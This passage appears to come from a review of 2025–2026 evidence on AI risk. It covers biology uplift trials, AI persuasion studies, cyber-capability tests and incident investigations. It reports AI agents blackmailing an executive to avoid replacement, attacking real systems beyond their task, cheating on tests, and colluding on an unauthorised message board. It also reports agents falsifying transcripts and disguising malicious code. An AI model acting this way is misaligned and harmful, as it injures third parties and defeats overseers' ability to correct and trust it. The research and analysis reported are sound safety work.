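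This weakens the most reassuring reading of the trial, that no chatbot can make up for a lack of practical skill. But it doesn't show how much a 2026 model would help. Some of the people who chose wrongly might have failed at the manual part anyway, and a correct answer helps only people who ask the right question and follow the advice. In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues still described trials with more advanced models as future work.

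The evidence of uplift is stronger for tasks that people do entirely at a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, some with AI and some with only the internet. With AI, the novices were 4.16 times as accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), and they beat experts who had no AI on three of the four question sets with an expert benchmark. However, the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, and ten of the novices alternated between the two conditions in a fixed order instead of a random one. The models working alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices were not getting the models' best performance.

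The models in both studies date mostly from the first half of 2025, so their age does not explain why only one study found large uplift. Some of the difference must come from the move to a laboratory, where people have to carry out the work as well as get good answers. Hong and colleagues suggest that trained biologists might gain more than novices from the same model, because they can recognise bad advice. If so, a null result for novices gives little reassurance about experts.

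Even a large uplift on these tasks would not translate directly into risk, because the trial did not test whether people could obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the tasks into one project. In Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters judged that a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely if a future repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift. In its summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, Active Site, which ran the trial, calls the results a snapshot and a baseline for later work. That seems right. The trial provides a method and a starting point for studying the models of late 2026, but it does not set an upper limit on their uplift.

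### Keeping up with the models

The trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, according to METR (2026). A leading set of biology test questions cost more, at $2.9 million, so money is a smaller obstacle than time. Hong and colleagues published their results six months after the last session, and by then developers had released newer models.

People who work without AI are also getting harder to find. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting such studies, warns that search engines now include AI and that participants may use chatbots at home after a session. Either would make the two groups more alike and hide some of the uplift. Hong and colleagues blocked AI tools on the comparison group's devices, and only four of its members reported using AI for the study.

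One way around the problem is to compare a newer model with an older one. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people had eight hours to make AI training software run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This design measures the gain from one model to the next, so it would miss any help that both models give.

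A more radical answer is to stop looking for significant differences. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a report on a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, argues that uplift studies should describe how AI changes people's behaviour, because regulators do not currently need a single yes-or-no answer. Detailed descriptions are useful, and the reanalysis by Rodriguez and colleagues depended on them. But developers make yes-or-no decisions about safeguards, and for those they need some idea of how large the effect could be.

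### Persuasion in a single conversation

Persuasion trials use similar methods, but they measure how much AI influences the people it talks to. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has run dozens of studies of AI influence with more than 80,000 participants, according to its *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026).

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a study that AISI supported, compared AI models with skilled human persuaders. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI model for a median of 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers did not tell them which they were talking to. A control group chatted with an AI model about something non-political.

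The human side included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinion by 8.3 points more than the control conversations did, and AI moved it 4.6 points more than they did (95% interval 3.1 to 6.1). AI also beat 19 professional canvassers by 5.9 points (4.3 to 7.5). In a separate experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. Canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and AI by 21.3 pence.

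AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can supply. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited AI to the length and speed of human replies, it tied with debaters who had received extra coaching.

Accuracy mattered much less, as false claims were about as persuasive as true ones and people were poor at telling them apart. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect, from manipulation, which deceives them. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested something closer to manipulation. AI models that were allowed to lie and told to argue for a conspiracy theory substantially raised belief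 in it. Instructing the models to give only accurate information greatly weakened the effect, and later corrections reversed it. Companies could therefore do quite a lot to prevent this kind of manipulation, but one that wanted to manipulate people could leave the instruction out.

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (0.4 to 3.3), and its effect on donations was no longer detectable.

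### Eight weeks of covert argument

People in these experiments had agreed to discuss a topic that someone else had chosen. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested whether a chatbot could persuade people who were using it for their own purposes. They built a general-purpose assistant and recruited 3,160 registered American voters, who used it for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, one group's assistant covertly argued against each user's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally. The other two groups had an ordinary assistant, and at the end one of them had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

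The covert campaign moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the open conversation by 0.36. In a vote on the proposal, the covert campaign would have shifted support by about 1 percentage point (−1.6 to 3.7) and the open conversation by 21 points (16.9 to 24.9).

The two trials seem to conflict because they measure different things. Hackenburg and colleagues measured how persuasive a conversation is once it happens, while Velez and colleagues also measured whether such conversations happen in ordinary use. The assistant raised basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the covert group never encountered the topic, even after the researchers added features that encouraged people to talk about the economy.

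The rarity of the covert arguments explains only part of the gap between the covert campaign and the open conversation. Velez and colleagues estimate that the covert campaign moved the people who received its arguments by 0.068 standard deviations, which is twice the average for the whole group but a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. The covert arguments were also much weaker because they were made in passing, with a median of 54 words on basic income per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one.

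Timing probably matters too. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, but many people in the covert group had last seen an argument days or weeks earlier. If the 21-point shift faded as quickly as the opinions in the British trial, only about 3 points would remain some months later. The issues and measures differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the lasting difference between the two methods is much smaller than 21 to 1. Velez and colleagues found some support for this effect of timing, as the covert effect was about three times as large among people whose conversations had offered an opening for the subject in the final 24 hours, though still well below that of the open conversation.

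The experiment probably made covert persuasion look stronger in some ways than it would be elsewhere, because few Americans have firm views on basic income and the researchers paid participants to have at least ten conversations a week. It probably also made covert persuasion look weaker in other ways, because the instructions were restrained and nobody had trained the models specifically to persuade. A bolder company could make its models persuade more aggressively, but users might notice. Even in this trial, participants in the covert group rated the assistant as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

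For elections, the second trial is the better guide to what a company could achieve by secretly changing its chatbot's instructions. The effect seems to be small, although a shift of 1 point could decide a close vote. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) also finds no evidence that the strong effects in studies have carried over to the real world. The first trial is more relevant where someone can count on a long conversation, as a scammer can with a victim who has already replied.

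Persuasion may also be more relevant to loss of control. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that a misaligned AI system could persuade the people whose job is to check it. Those people read the system's arguments all day, so it would have many chances to persuade them. Neither trial tested people who were on guard as these checkers would be, or who had the authority to switch the system off.

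## Tests of what models can do and how they behave

Tests on a model alone are quicker than trials with volunteers, so developers and government institutes can often finish them before a release. To measure capability, testers tell the model to attempt a task, give it suitable tools and often switch off the safeguards that would block the attempt. To measure behaviour, they give the model an ordinary job, such as handling email or fixing a program, and watch whether it deceives someone, breaks a rule or does damage nobody asked for.

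For misalignment to cause harm, a model must both be able to do something damaging and try to do it. An agent that keeps trying to copy itself to an outside server but always fails does little harm. If it could succeed but never tries, the ability poses no misalignment risk, though a criminal might still use it. Suppose an agent attempts some damaging act in one job out of 10,000 and succeeds in 80% of its attempts. Over a million jobs, it would succeed 80 times (1,000,000 × 0.0001 × 0.8). Reducing either rate to zero would prevent all of these successes. But a behaviour test with 300 runs would have only a 3% chance of catching even one attempt, so a clean result would not rule out rare attempts.

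Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) relies on evidence about both what models can do and how they behave. Anthropic claims that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and very unlikely to be severely misaligned across many situations without the company knowing. As models improve, the capability claim will get harder to defend, and the case will depend more on behaviour and safeguards.

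The risk of misuse depends on what a model can do and whether its safeguards hold, because a person supplies the intention. The security company Gray Swan tests safeguards itself and publishes the results in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. A single attempt to get help with biological weapons had a 2.9% chance of breaking the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and a 6.2% chance on Google's Gemini 4 Neon.

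### Breaking into a company network

A cyber range is an isolated computer network on which people or AI systems can practise attacks. In *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the UK institute AISI used a new range called Zero Energy, which imitates a company's network. The range's designers had analysed the likely threats, put the design through a security review, and planted no way in, so a model had to find a route that nobody had intended.

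GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12 of its tests, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-6 Astra completed 11 before an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol, which AISI included for comparison, completed none.

The Zero Energy result can't be explained as models solving textbook exercises, an objection sceptics could raise about the many earlier cyber tests that contained a deliberate flaw. But Zero Energy is a single network, so the result doesn't show how often models would succeed against companies in general. AISI also disabled the models' cyber safeguards for the tests, and it notes that the results don't reflect performance with safeguards on, as they are in the public versions.

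OpenAI had already made a similar judgement. It said in September that Astra had reached its "critical" threshold for cybersecurity and that only trusted testers would get the most powerful abilities at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). In the 2025 version of OpenAI's safety framework, "critical" covers models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help.

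Anthropic's public findings are less dramatic. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes how the company tested the model before release. It reports that the model equals or beats Claude Mythos 5.1 on every cyber test in the document, but shows no sign of being able to develop novel offensive capabilities. Because the companies and AISI used different tests, these findings don't show whether Anthropic's model is behind OpenAI's. The card also gives a reason to care about safeguards, since Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model in one set of agent tests run without the usual extra protections.

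Skill at breaking into networks is relevant to misalignment as well as crime, because an agent that can find an unplanned route into a company's network may also be able to escape the network where its developer runs it.

### Weaknesses in cryptography

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), the companies say that the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed, and that there is no immediate threat to the public. They say the findings do not affect the post-quantum standards of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which use different mathematics. Both companies had expected to take several years to move their own systems to those standards, but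 now plan to do so by the first half of 2027.

The December findings concern cryptography that people rely on now, a large step from what Anthropic had reported in July. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes two attacks that researchers found with Claude Mythos Preview. One significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and the other worked against a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither attack affected any system in use.

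Outsiders cannot yet judge how serious the findings are, because the companies have not named any algorithms and are withholding their methods. According to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026), three US agencies announced on 2 December that there was no immediate and widespread threat, but on the same day one of them, the National Security Agency, separately called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information. Both descriptions could fit a weakness that is serious but hard to exploit today. The companies also have not explained how much of the work the models did, so the announcement is better evidence of what experts can do with these models than of what the models can do alone.

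There is good reason for the secrecy, because a new way to break a cipher is itself dangerous knowledge, whereas a published score on a cyber range gives an attacker little help. But secrecy may only delay others from learning the same things. Two companies found weaknesses separately, which suggests that others with similar models could too, and the companies point out that labs outside the United States are also doing research.

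### Anthropic's two biology thresholds

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes two thresholds for judging chemical and biological capability. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could do the job of experts whose scarcity holds back the development of new weapons. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) likewise has separate biological tests for two levels, High and Critical.

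Anthropic treats Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. The model did only modestly better or worse than Mythos 5.1 across the tests and still had several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2.

The company came to the same conclusion about Mythos 5.2 in November. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations have to apply for access to Mythos. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the main results of an exercise in which people used the model for demanding research tasks, including one scenario on bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and another on rare earths.

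- Of the 16 participants in each scenario, 13 in the bacteriophage one and 14 in the rare-earth one said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model.
- Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5.
- No report so far had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.
- The model showed "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as exaggerating how new a minor variation was.

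The estimated labour saved nearly doubled, from 8.4 to 15 days, but CB-2 concerns rare expertise, and a model that quickly produces plans with low feasibility scores has not replaced the experts. The estimates are also guesses about what would have happened without AI, and the laboratory trial by Hong's team suggested that people may guess badly.

Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 is below CB-2, but asks what score would have put it above and doubts that this method would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability. The criticism is fair, since a developer could fix a score beforehand, just as researchers register the main outcome of a trial. But a model might reach that score on a narrow test without the general judgement that the threshold is meant to capture. The definition of a threshold can also change, as Anthropic's August risk report lists an updated threshold for novel weapons.

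### Agents that face replacement

The best-known test of misaligned behaviour is *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), in which Aengus Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere tested 16 models from several developers as email agents at fictional companies. In one scenario, the emails showed that an executive who planned to replace the agent was having an affair, and nobody suggested that the agent use this information.

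When the company's plans also conflicted with the agent's assigned goal, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail in 96% of runs. The rate was 80% for GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta, and 79% for DeepSeek-R1. Without a threat of replacement or a conflict over goals, the models almost never did it, which shows that the pressure caused the blackmail. Explicit instructions against such conduct made it less common but did not stop it.

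These models are several generations old, so the percentages are out of date. The experiment is still useful because it tests part of Carlsmith's argument, that a system with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off. But the agents may have been continuing a familiar plot, since models learn from human writing, which is full of stories in which a cornered character finds a damaging secret and uses it. The harm to the executive would be the same under either explanation, but the two make different predictions. A model that plans strategically should misbehave whenever doing so advances its goals, while one that imitates stories should misbehave mostly in dramatic situations.

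AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes a more recent test in a much less dramatic situation. AISI asked GPT-6 Astra only to complete a cybersecurity evaluation, but the model carried out several kinds of attack that it had no permission for, including supply-chain attacks, which target software that others depend on. It did so more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. Another AI model simulated the whole environment, so no real system was at risk. AISI chose this subject because several AI systems had done similar things to real targets during tests.

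Public test results for GPT-6 Astra are therefore worrying on both capability and behaviour. The model got through a well-designed network when AISI asked it to, and in another test it attempted forbidden attacks without being asked. AISI had switched off cyber safeguards in both tests, and it is not possible to tell from simulated attacks whether real ones would have worked. Even so, it is not safe to assume that the model lacks the ability to carry out such attacks or that it will reliably behave well.

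### How narrow training can cause broad misbehaviour

These tests show what a model does but not what caused it. One possible cause, studied in research on emergent misalignment, is that training a model on a narrow kind of bad conduct can change its behaviour much more widely.

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without warning the user. They then asked the retrained model about unrelated subjects. On eight selected questions, it gave misaligned answers, such as that AI should rule over humans, about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o gave none. On a wider set of questions that the team had registered in advance, the retrained model's rate was about 6%.

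The team also trained a model on similar code, except that the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The misaligned answers almost entirely disappeared, so the flawed code alone did not cause them. The model trained on the first set of examples seems to have learned to act like an assistant that is willing to harm its users.

Later studies found the effect in other models and began to explain it. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), by Edward Turner and colleagues, reports it at rates of up to 40% in models trained on bad advice about medicine, finance or sport, some of them very small. Researchers at OpenAI found a pattern of internal activity, which they linked to a "toxic persona", that could predict the misbehaviour. They also found that further training on a few hundred good examples largely removed the misbehaviour. Betley and colleagues reported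 a rate of about 50% for GPT-4.1 in an extended version of their study, published in *Nature* in January 2026, but that model and the others in these studies are now old too.

A sensible developer would not train a product on examples like these, so the experiments leave open whether ordinary training could have the same effect. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, came closer to normal practice. Reward hacking means passing the check on a task without doing what the task was for. The team gave a model documents about ways to cheat, then trained it on coding tasks that Anthropic had used for real models. After the model learned to cheat, it also did worse things that nobody had rewarded. When asked to help with code for a safety project, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. Standard safety training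 corrected its answers in conversation but not all of its conduct as an agent. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting was simpler and worked better, reducing the wider misbehaviour by 75% to 90%, apparently because the model no longer associated cheating with being bad.

Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that Anthropic published further research in August 2026, which again found that cheating during training led to more serious misalignment.

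This work partly explains how ordinary training might produce a dangerous system, an explanation Shah found missing from early threat models. It starts with specification gaming, a fault that developers already know is common. It does not yet explain how a model would come to pursue one hidden aim consistently over months. The models in these experiments misbehaved only some of the time, and the researchers found the misbehavior fairly easy to notice.

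### How often current agents cheat

Cheating in training may lead to worse conduct, so it is worth measuring how often finished models cheat. Gray Swan's tracker, which went public in early December 2026, includes a cheating test of 20 models. Each model does ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios across 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. Faisal describes a case in which an agent that had to free up storage deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report it.

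| Model | Share of runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 models | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Four models whose weights anyone can download | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The margins of error are wide (1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5), so the order of the best few models could be partly luck, but luck cannot explain the gap between them and the bottom two. The rates also vary a lot within one company. Google made both Gemini 4 Neon, at 8.0%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash, so frequent cheating does not seem to be an unavoidable result of how a company builds its models. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself but also sells private ones to AI developers, which gives it a possible conflict of interest.

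An average over 25 scenarios can hide important differences. A model would score 4% if it cheated once in every 25 runs whatever the task, or if it cheated every time in one scenario and never in the others. A developer could fix the second problem, but not the first, with a rule for that kind of task.

Other tests give quite different rates for the same models. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that, on a benchmark still in development, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs and Opus 5.5 in about 30%. The two models tie on Gray Swan's tracker. A cheating rate is therefore useful for comparing models on one set of tasks, but it is a poor guide to how often a model will cheat elsewhere.

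Such behaviour is also hard to detect. The same author at first took several of the Fable 5.2 cases for false alarms because the model's account of its solutions sounded honest, but then found that the account did not match the code. AISI uses an AI monitor to look for forbidden actions in its tests and treats the results as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) builds shortcuts into its tasks so that software can detect automatically whether an agent has taken one, without relying on a person's or an AI monitor's judgement.

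Cheating also makes capability tests less reliable. NIST describes agents that solved test problems by finding information they would not have in a realistic setting, so their scores overstate their skill. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that all five models in one set of AISI's cyber tests cheated. When the testers asked about it afterwards, the models called the cheating wrong less than half the time.

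Most tests examine one agent at a time, but companies increasingly run agents in teams. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, using six frontier models. When the agents knew that any work passing the visible tests would count, 33% cheated before seeing any teammate's work. Among those who saw a teammate's cheat succeed, 94% cheated. After an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% of agents still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, the rate was 44% among those with a cheating neighbour and 2% among the rest. A model that rarely cheats on its own could therefore cheat much more often in a team, and catching the first cheat may not be enough if other agents can still see it.

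### Artificial settings and unclear rules

Critics of *Agentic Misalignment* say that its setting is contrived. The emails contained a threat, a perfect means of blackmail and little else, and the agent had few other ways to protect its goal. Lynch and colleagues conceded much of this, and said they knew of no such case in real use. The 96% is the rate of blackmail in a situation that the researchers designed to provoke it, so it does not measure how often such situations arise.

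The researchers defend the scenario as a stress test, which is supposed to be extreme. Engineers load a bridge beyond its normal traffic to find out how it fails, and it is better to discover blackmail in a fictional setting than after it has happened to a real executive. This justifies running the test, but not using its percentages as forecasts. Developers have also made their settings more realistic. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes an audit with thousands of simulated scenarios, alongside new tests with longer tasks, impossible tasks and situations based on real incidents. The model had the best audit results of any so far, and was much less likely than other recent models to act outside its limits.

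A related criticism is that the instructions in some tests invite the behaviour. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, repeated an experiment in which OpenAI's Astra had to show its ability at chess. Astra used a chess program in all 20 attempts without saying so. But a model trained to use tools might reasonably count them as part of its ability. When Hoang defined "your own ability" as the model's own reasoning, Astra used the program in none of five attempts. Five attempts is a small sample, but a difference that large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

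Some apparent cheating is therefore misunderstanding, and clearer rules can prevent it. The complaint applies less to AISI's cyber tests, which count only actions that are outside the task's scope or explicitly prohibited. It also doesn't excuse the agent's failure to mention the chess program, since an agent unsure of the rules could have said what it had done. Users often give vague instructions, so a model that takes the most convenient reading will cause trouble outside tests too. For *Agentic Misalignment*, the best reply is that some models resorted to blackmail even when the researchers removed the conflict over goals and left only the threat of replacement.

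Models that recognise a test may behave better in it than in ordinary use, as peralice tentatively suggests Fable 5.2 does. Good behaviour in a test is therefore weaker evidence than bad behaviour.

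## Incidents in testing and in real use

Incidents avoid some weaknesses of planned tests. The targets are real, nobody arranged the situation to provoke bad behaviour, and the problems are often ones testers had not thought to look for. Even so, the most serious known incidents of 2026 began inside tests, when agents practising attacks on mock targets attacked real ones.

Incidents also lack the comparison group that an experiment would have, so an incident alone does not show whether another model, or the same model with clearer instructions, would have done the same thing. Researchers also usually do not know how many opportunities agents had to cause such incidents. Three break-ins would be alarming in 100 opportunities, but much less so in 10 million.

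### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity exercises. Each agent had to use a known weakness in a piece of software to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. The instructions prohibited getting the flag any other way. OpenAI intended the agents to work alone and offline, but this isolation failed. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that nobody had authorised. About 700 of them later attacked Hugging Face, a company outside their task.

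Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI reconstructing what had happened. About 95% of the agents ran on an internal model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol with its cyber safeguards off. Many agents had been stuck on tasks that may have had no solution. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that these 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board.

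The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to help them cheat on the benchmark. They had found a way to get the right flags without using the intended weakness, but they expected an automated scorer to check their method, so they looked for clues about the scorer. OpenAI's version of the benchmark had no such check, so the attack could not have improved any score.

The agents were well organised, though they sometimes got in each other's way. One acted as a coordinator and gave out roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Others ran experiments to get results that might help the group, even though the experiments were likely to ruin their own attempts. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% soon joined in. Agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but they wanted to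 help their "peers". At least one refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious.

Vaid's experiments on how cheating spreads between agents look less artificial after this. But the 90% figure applies to agents that had already spent hours among others looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so the 700 attackers were at most about 3.5% of the total.

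OpenAI, unlike METR, examined how the behaviour arose in training. During a training run that contributed to the main model, complicated forms of cheating became more common, and the training then reinforced them. Unauthorised communication between agents also increased. OpenAI says the reinforcement may have contributed to the behaviour. MacDiarmid and colleagues deliberately produced a similar result, in which a model that learned to cheat went on to do worse things.

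The known damage was small for an attack by 700 agents. They ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took a limited amount of private data, and copied some private evaluation data into a public dataset. They also gained full control of a research cluster at OpenAI, though OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data or its products. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) said the company had reported the intrusion to law enforcement. The company did not yet know whose agents were responsible, and OpenAI came forward five days later. Hugging Face's chief executive then said he believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

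Statements about damage can be narrower than they sound. Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that OpenAI later updated its description of the incident to include limited use of four accounts on outside services. Investigators found no bulk copying in the logs they reviewed, but Dubach points out that this does not prove that nothing left the network.

### What METR could not see

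METR had unusually good access, including about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' unedited reasoning. But OpenAI chose the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the agents' first message boards, set up in May, and their later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI had also locked away the main model, so the investigators could not run it to test how it would have behaved with different instructions. Their agreement also excluded the question of whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

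The evidence was less reliable than ordinary computer records. Agents had researched ways to falsify their transcripts, and about 7% of the transcripts METR examined contained false entries. The false entries it found were small, obvious trials, but skilful falsification would have been harder to spot.

The transcripts were also far too long for three people to read, so METR relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them, although that model had taken part in the attack. METR did not catch the model lying, but was not confident that it would have caught a lie. It warns that the model may have exaggerated how cleverly the agents coordinated. The broad facts, such as the number of agents and the existence of the attack, do not depend much on the model's analysis.

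OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report. METR says the report notes every removal that was important to its conclusions. METR also admits that, in some editorial decisions, it considered the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators in.

### Anthropic's four incidents

Nine days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described three cases in which Claude models had gained access to real organisations' systems. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts but missed a set containing a fourth case. It then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, and Anthropic found no other case as severe.

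| Model | What it did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software in the main public library of Python packages | 15 outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a company's database |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Mistook a real company for a fictional target with a similar name | It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records |
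| Internal research model | Broke into unrelated accounts | It stopped when it realised that the accounts were real |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task | Anthropic's preliminary view is that this was no more severe than the others |

The rate of four cases in 481 million transcripts is less reassuring than it sounds, because Anthropic deliberately searched broadly and included many tests and training tasks that had nothing to do with hacking. A more useful rate would count only runs in which an agent had a hacking task and an open connection, and there must be far fewer of those.

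All four cases happened in exercises built by the same outside partner. The instructions told the models they had no internet access, but a set-up error had left the connection open. In July, Anthropic thought the incidents were closer to operational failures than to misalignment, because of this error and because the models kept writing that the systems they attacked were simulated.

By September it had changed its mind, mostly because of experiments on the Mythos 5 transcript. Researchers showed fresh copies of the model the results of each action, one at a time and without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged 79% of the results to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly described what it saw as real after only 1% of its actions. The model could recognise the evidence, but interpreted it differently while pursuing the task.

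In another experiment, the researchers replayed the moment when the model was about to commit to publishing the malicious software. When they added evidence that the internet was real, the share of replays in which the model wrote that it might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45%. The model abandoned the original route only when a message explicitly stated that the target was on the public internet, and in 22% of those replays it still looked for a simulated place to publish.

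Anthropic now describes the behaviour as biased reasoning combined with recklessness. Because the replays started partway through, some of the misbehaviour may have come from a tendency to continue whatever the transcript already contained. The effect of reminding the model about the limits of the task supports this. The model stopped immediately in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it read, but in 40% when three more steps of its own work followed the reminder. This tendency is a serious fault in agents that work alone for 10 to 34 hours, as these did.

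### The UK test of Mythos 5

In AISI's incident, the institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off their cyber safeguards to measure what they could do at their best. On 28 July its security team noticed unusual data transfers. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of one exercise across seven models. In ten of the runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations.

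Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that Mythos 5 was responsible for nine of the ten cases, out of 43 runs. That is 21% of its runs, compared with one in 35 (3%) for GPT-5.6 Sol. A gap this large would be unlikely to arise by chance if the runs were independent, but they were not entirely independent. One agent left public messages and reusable accounts for others working on the same exercise, and later agents found and used them. The instructions in some runs also wrongly suggested that no permitted solution existed.

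In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and used several fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer to accept it. When someone publicly questioned the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. AISI says that in several cases, the attempts failed because of human vigilance rather than any technical barrier.

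In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated this case in a simulation for AISI. They edited the model's summary of its own work to include evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. After about four such edits, Mythos 5 usually said, when they asked it directly, that an attack would harm a real person. But it kept attacking in every run, even after 16 edits. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 runs.

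Five other models, including Opus 5 and GPT-5.5, also frequently attacked in situations where they said an attack would harm real people. Asking a model whether an action is wrong is therefore a poor way to predict whether it will take that action. But the result depends on the question. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models, all Anthropic's, showed a clear gap between what they said and what they did.

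### Why newer models behaved better

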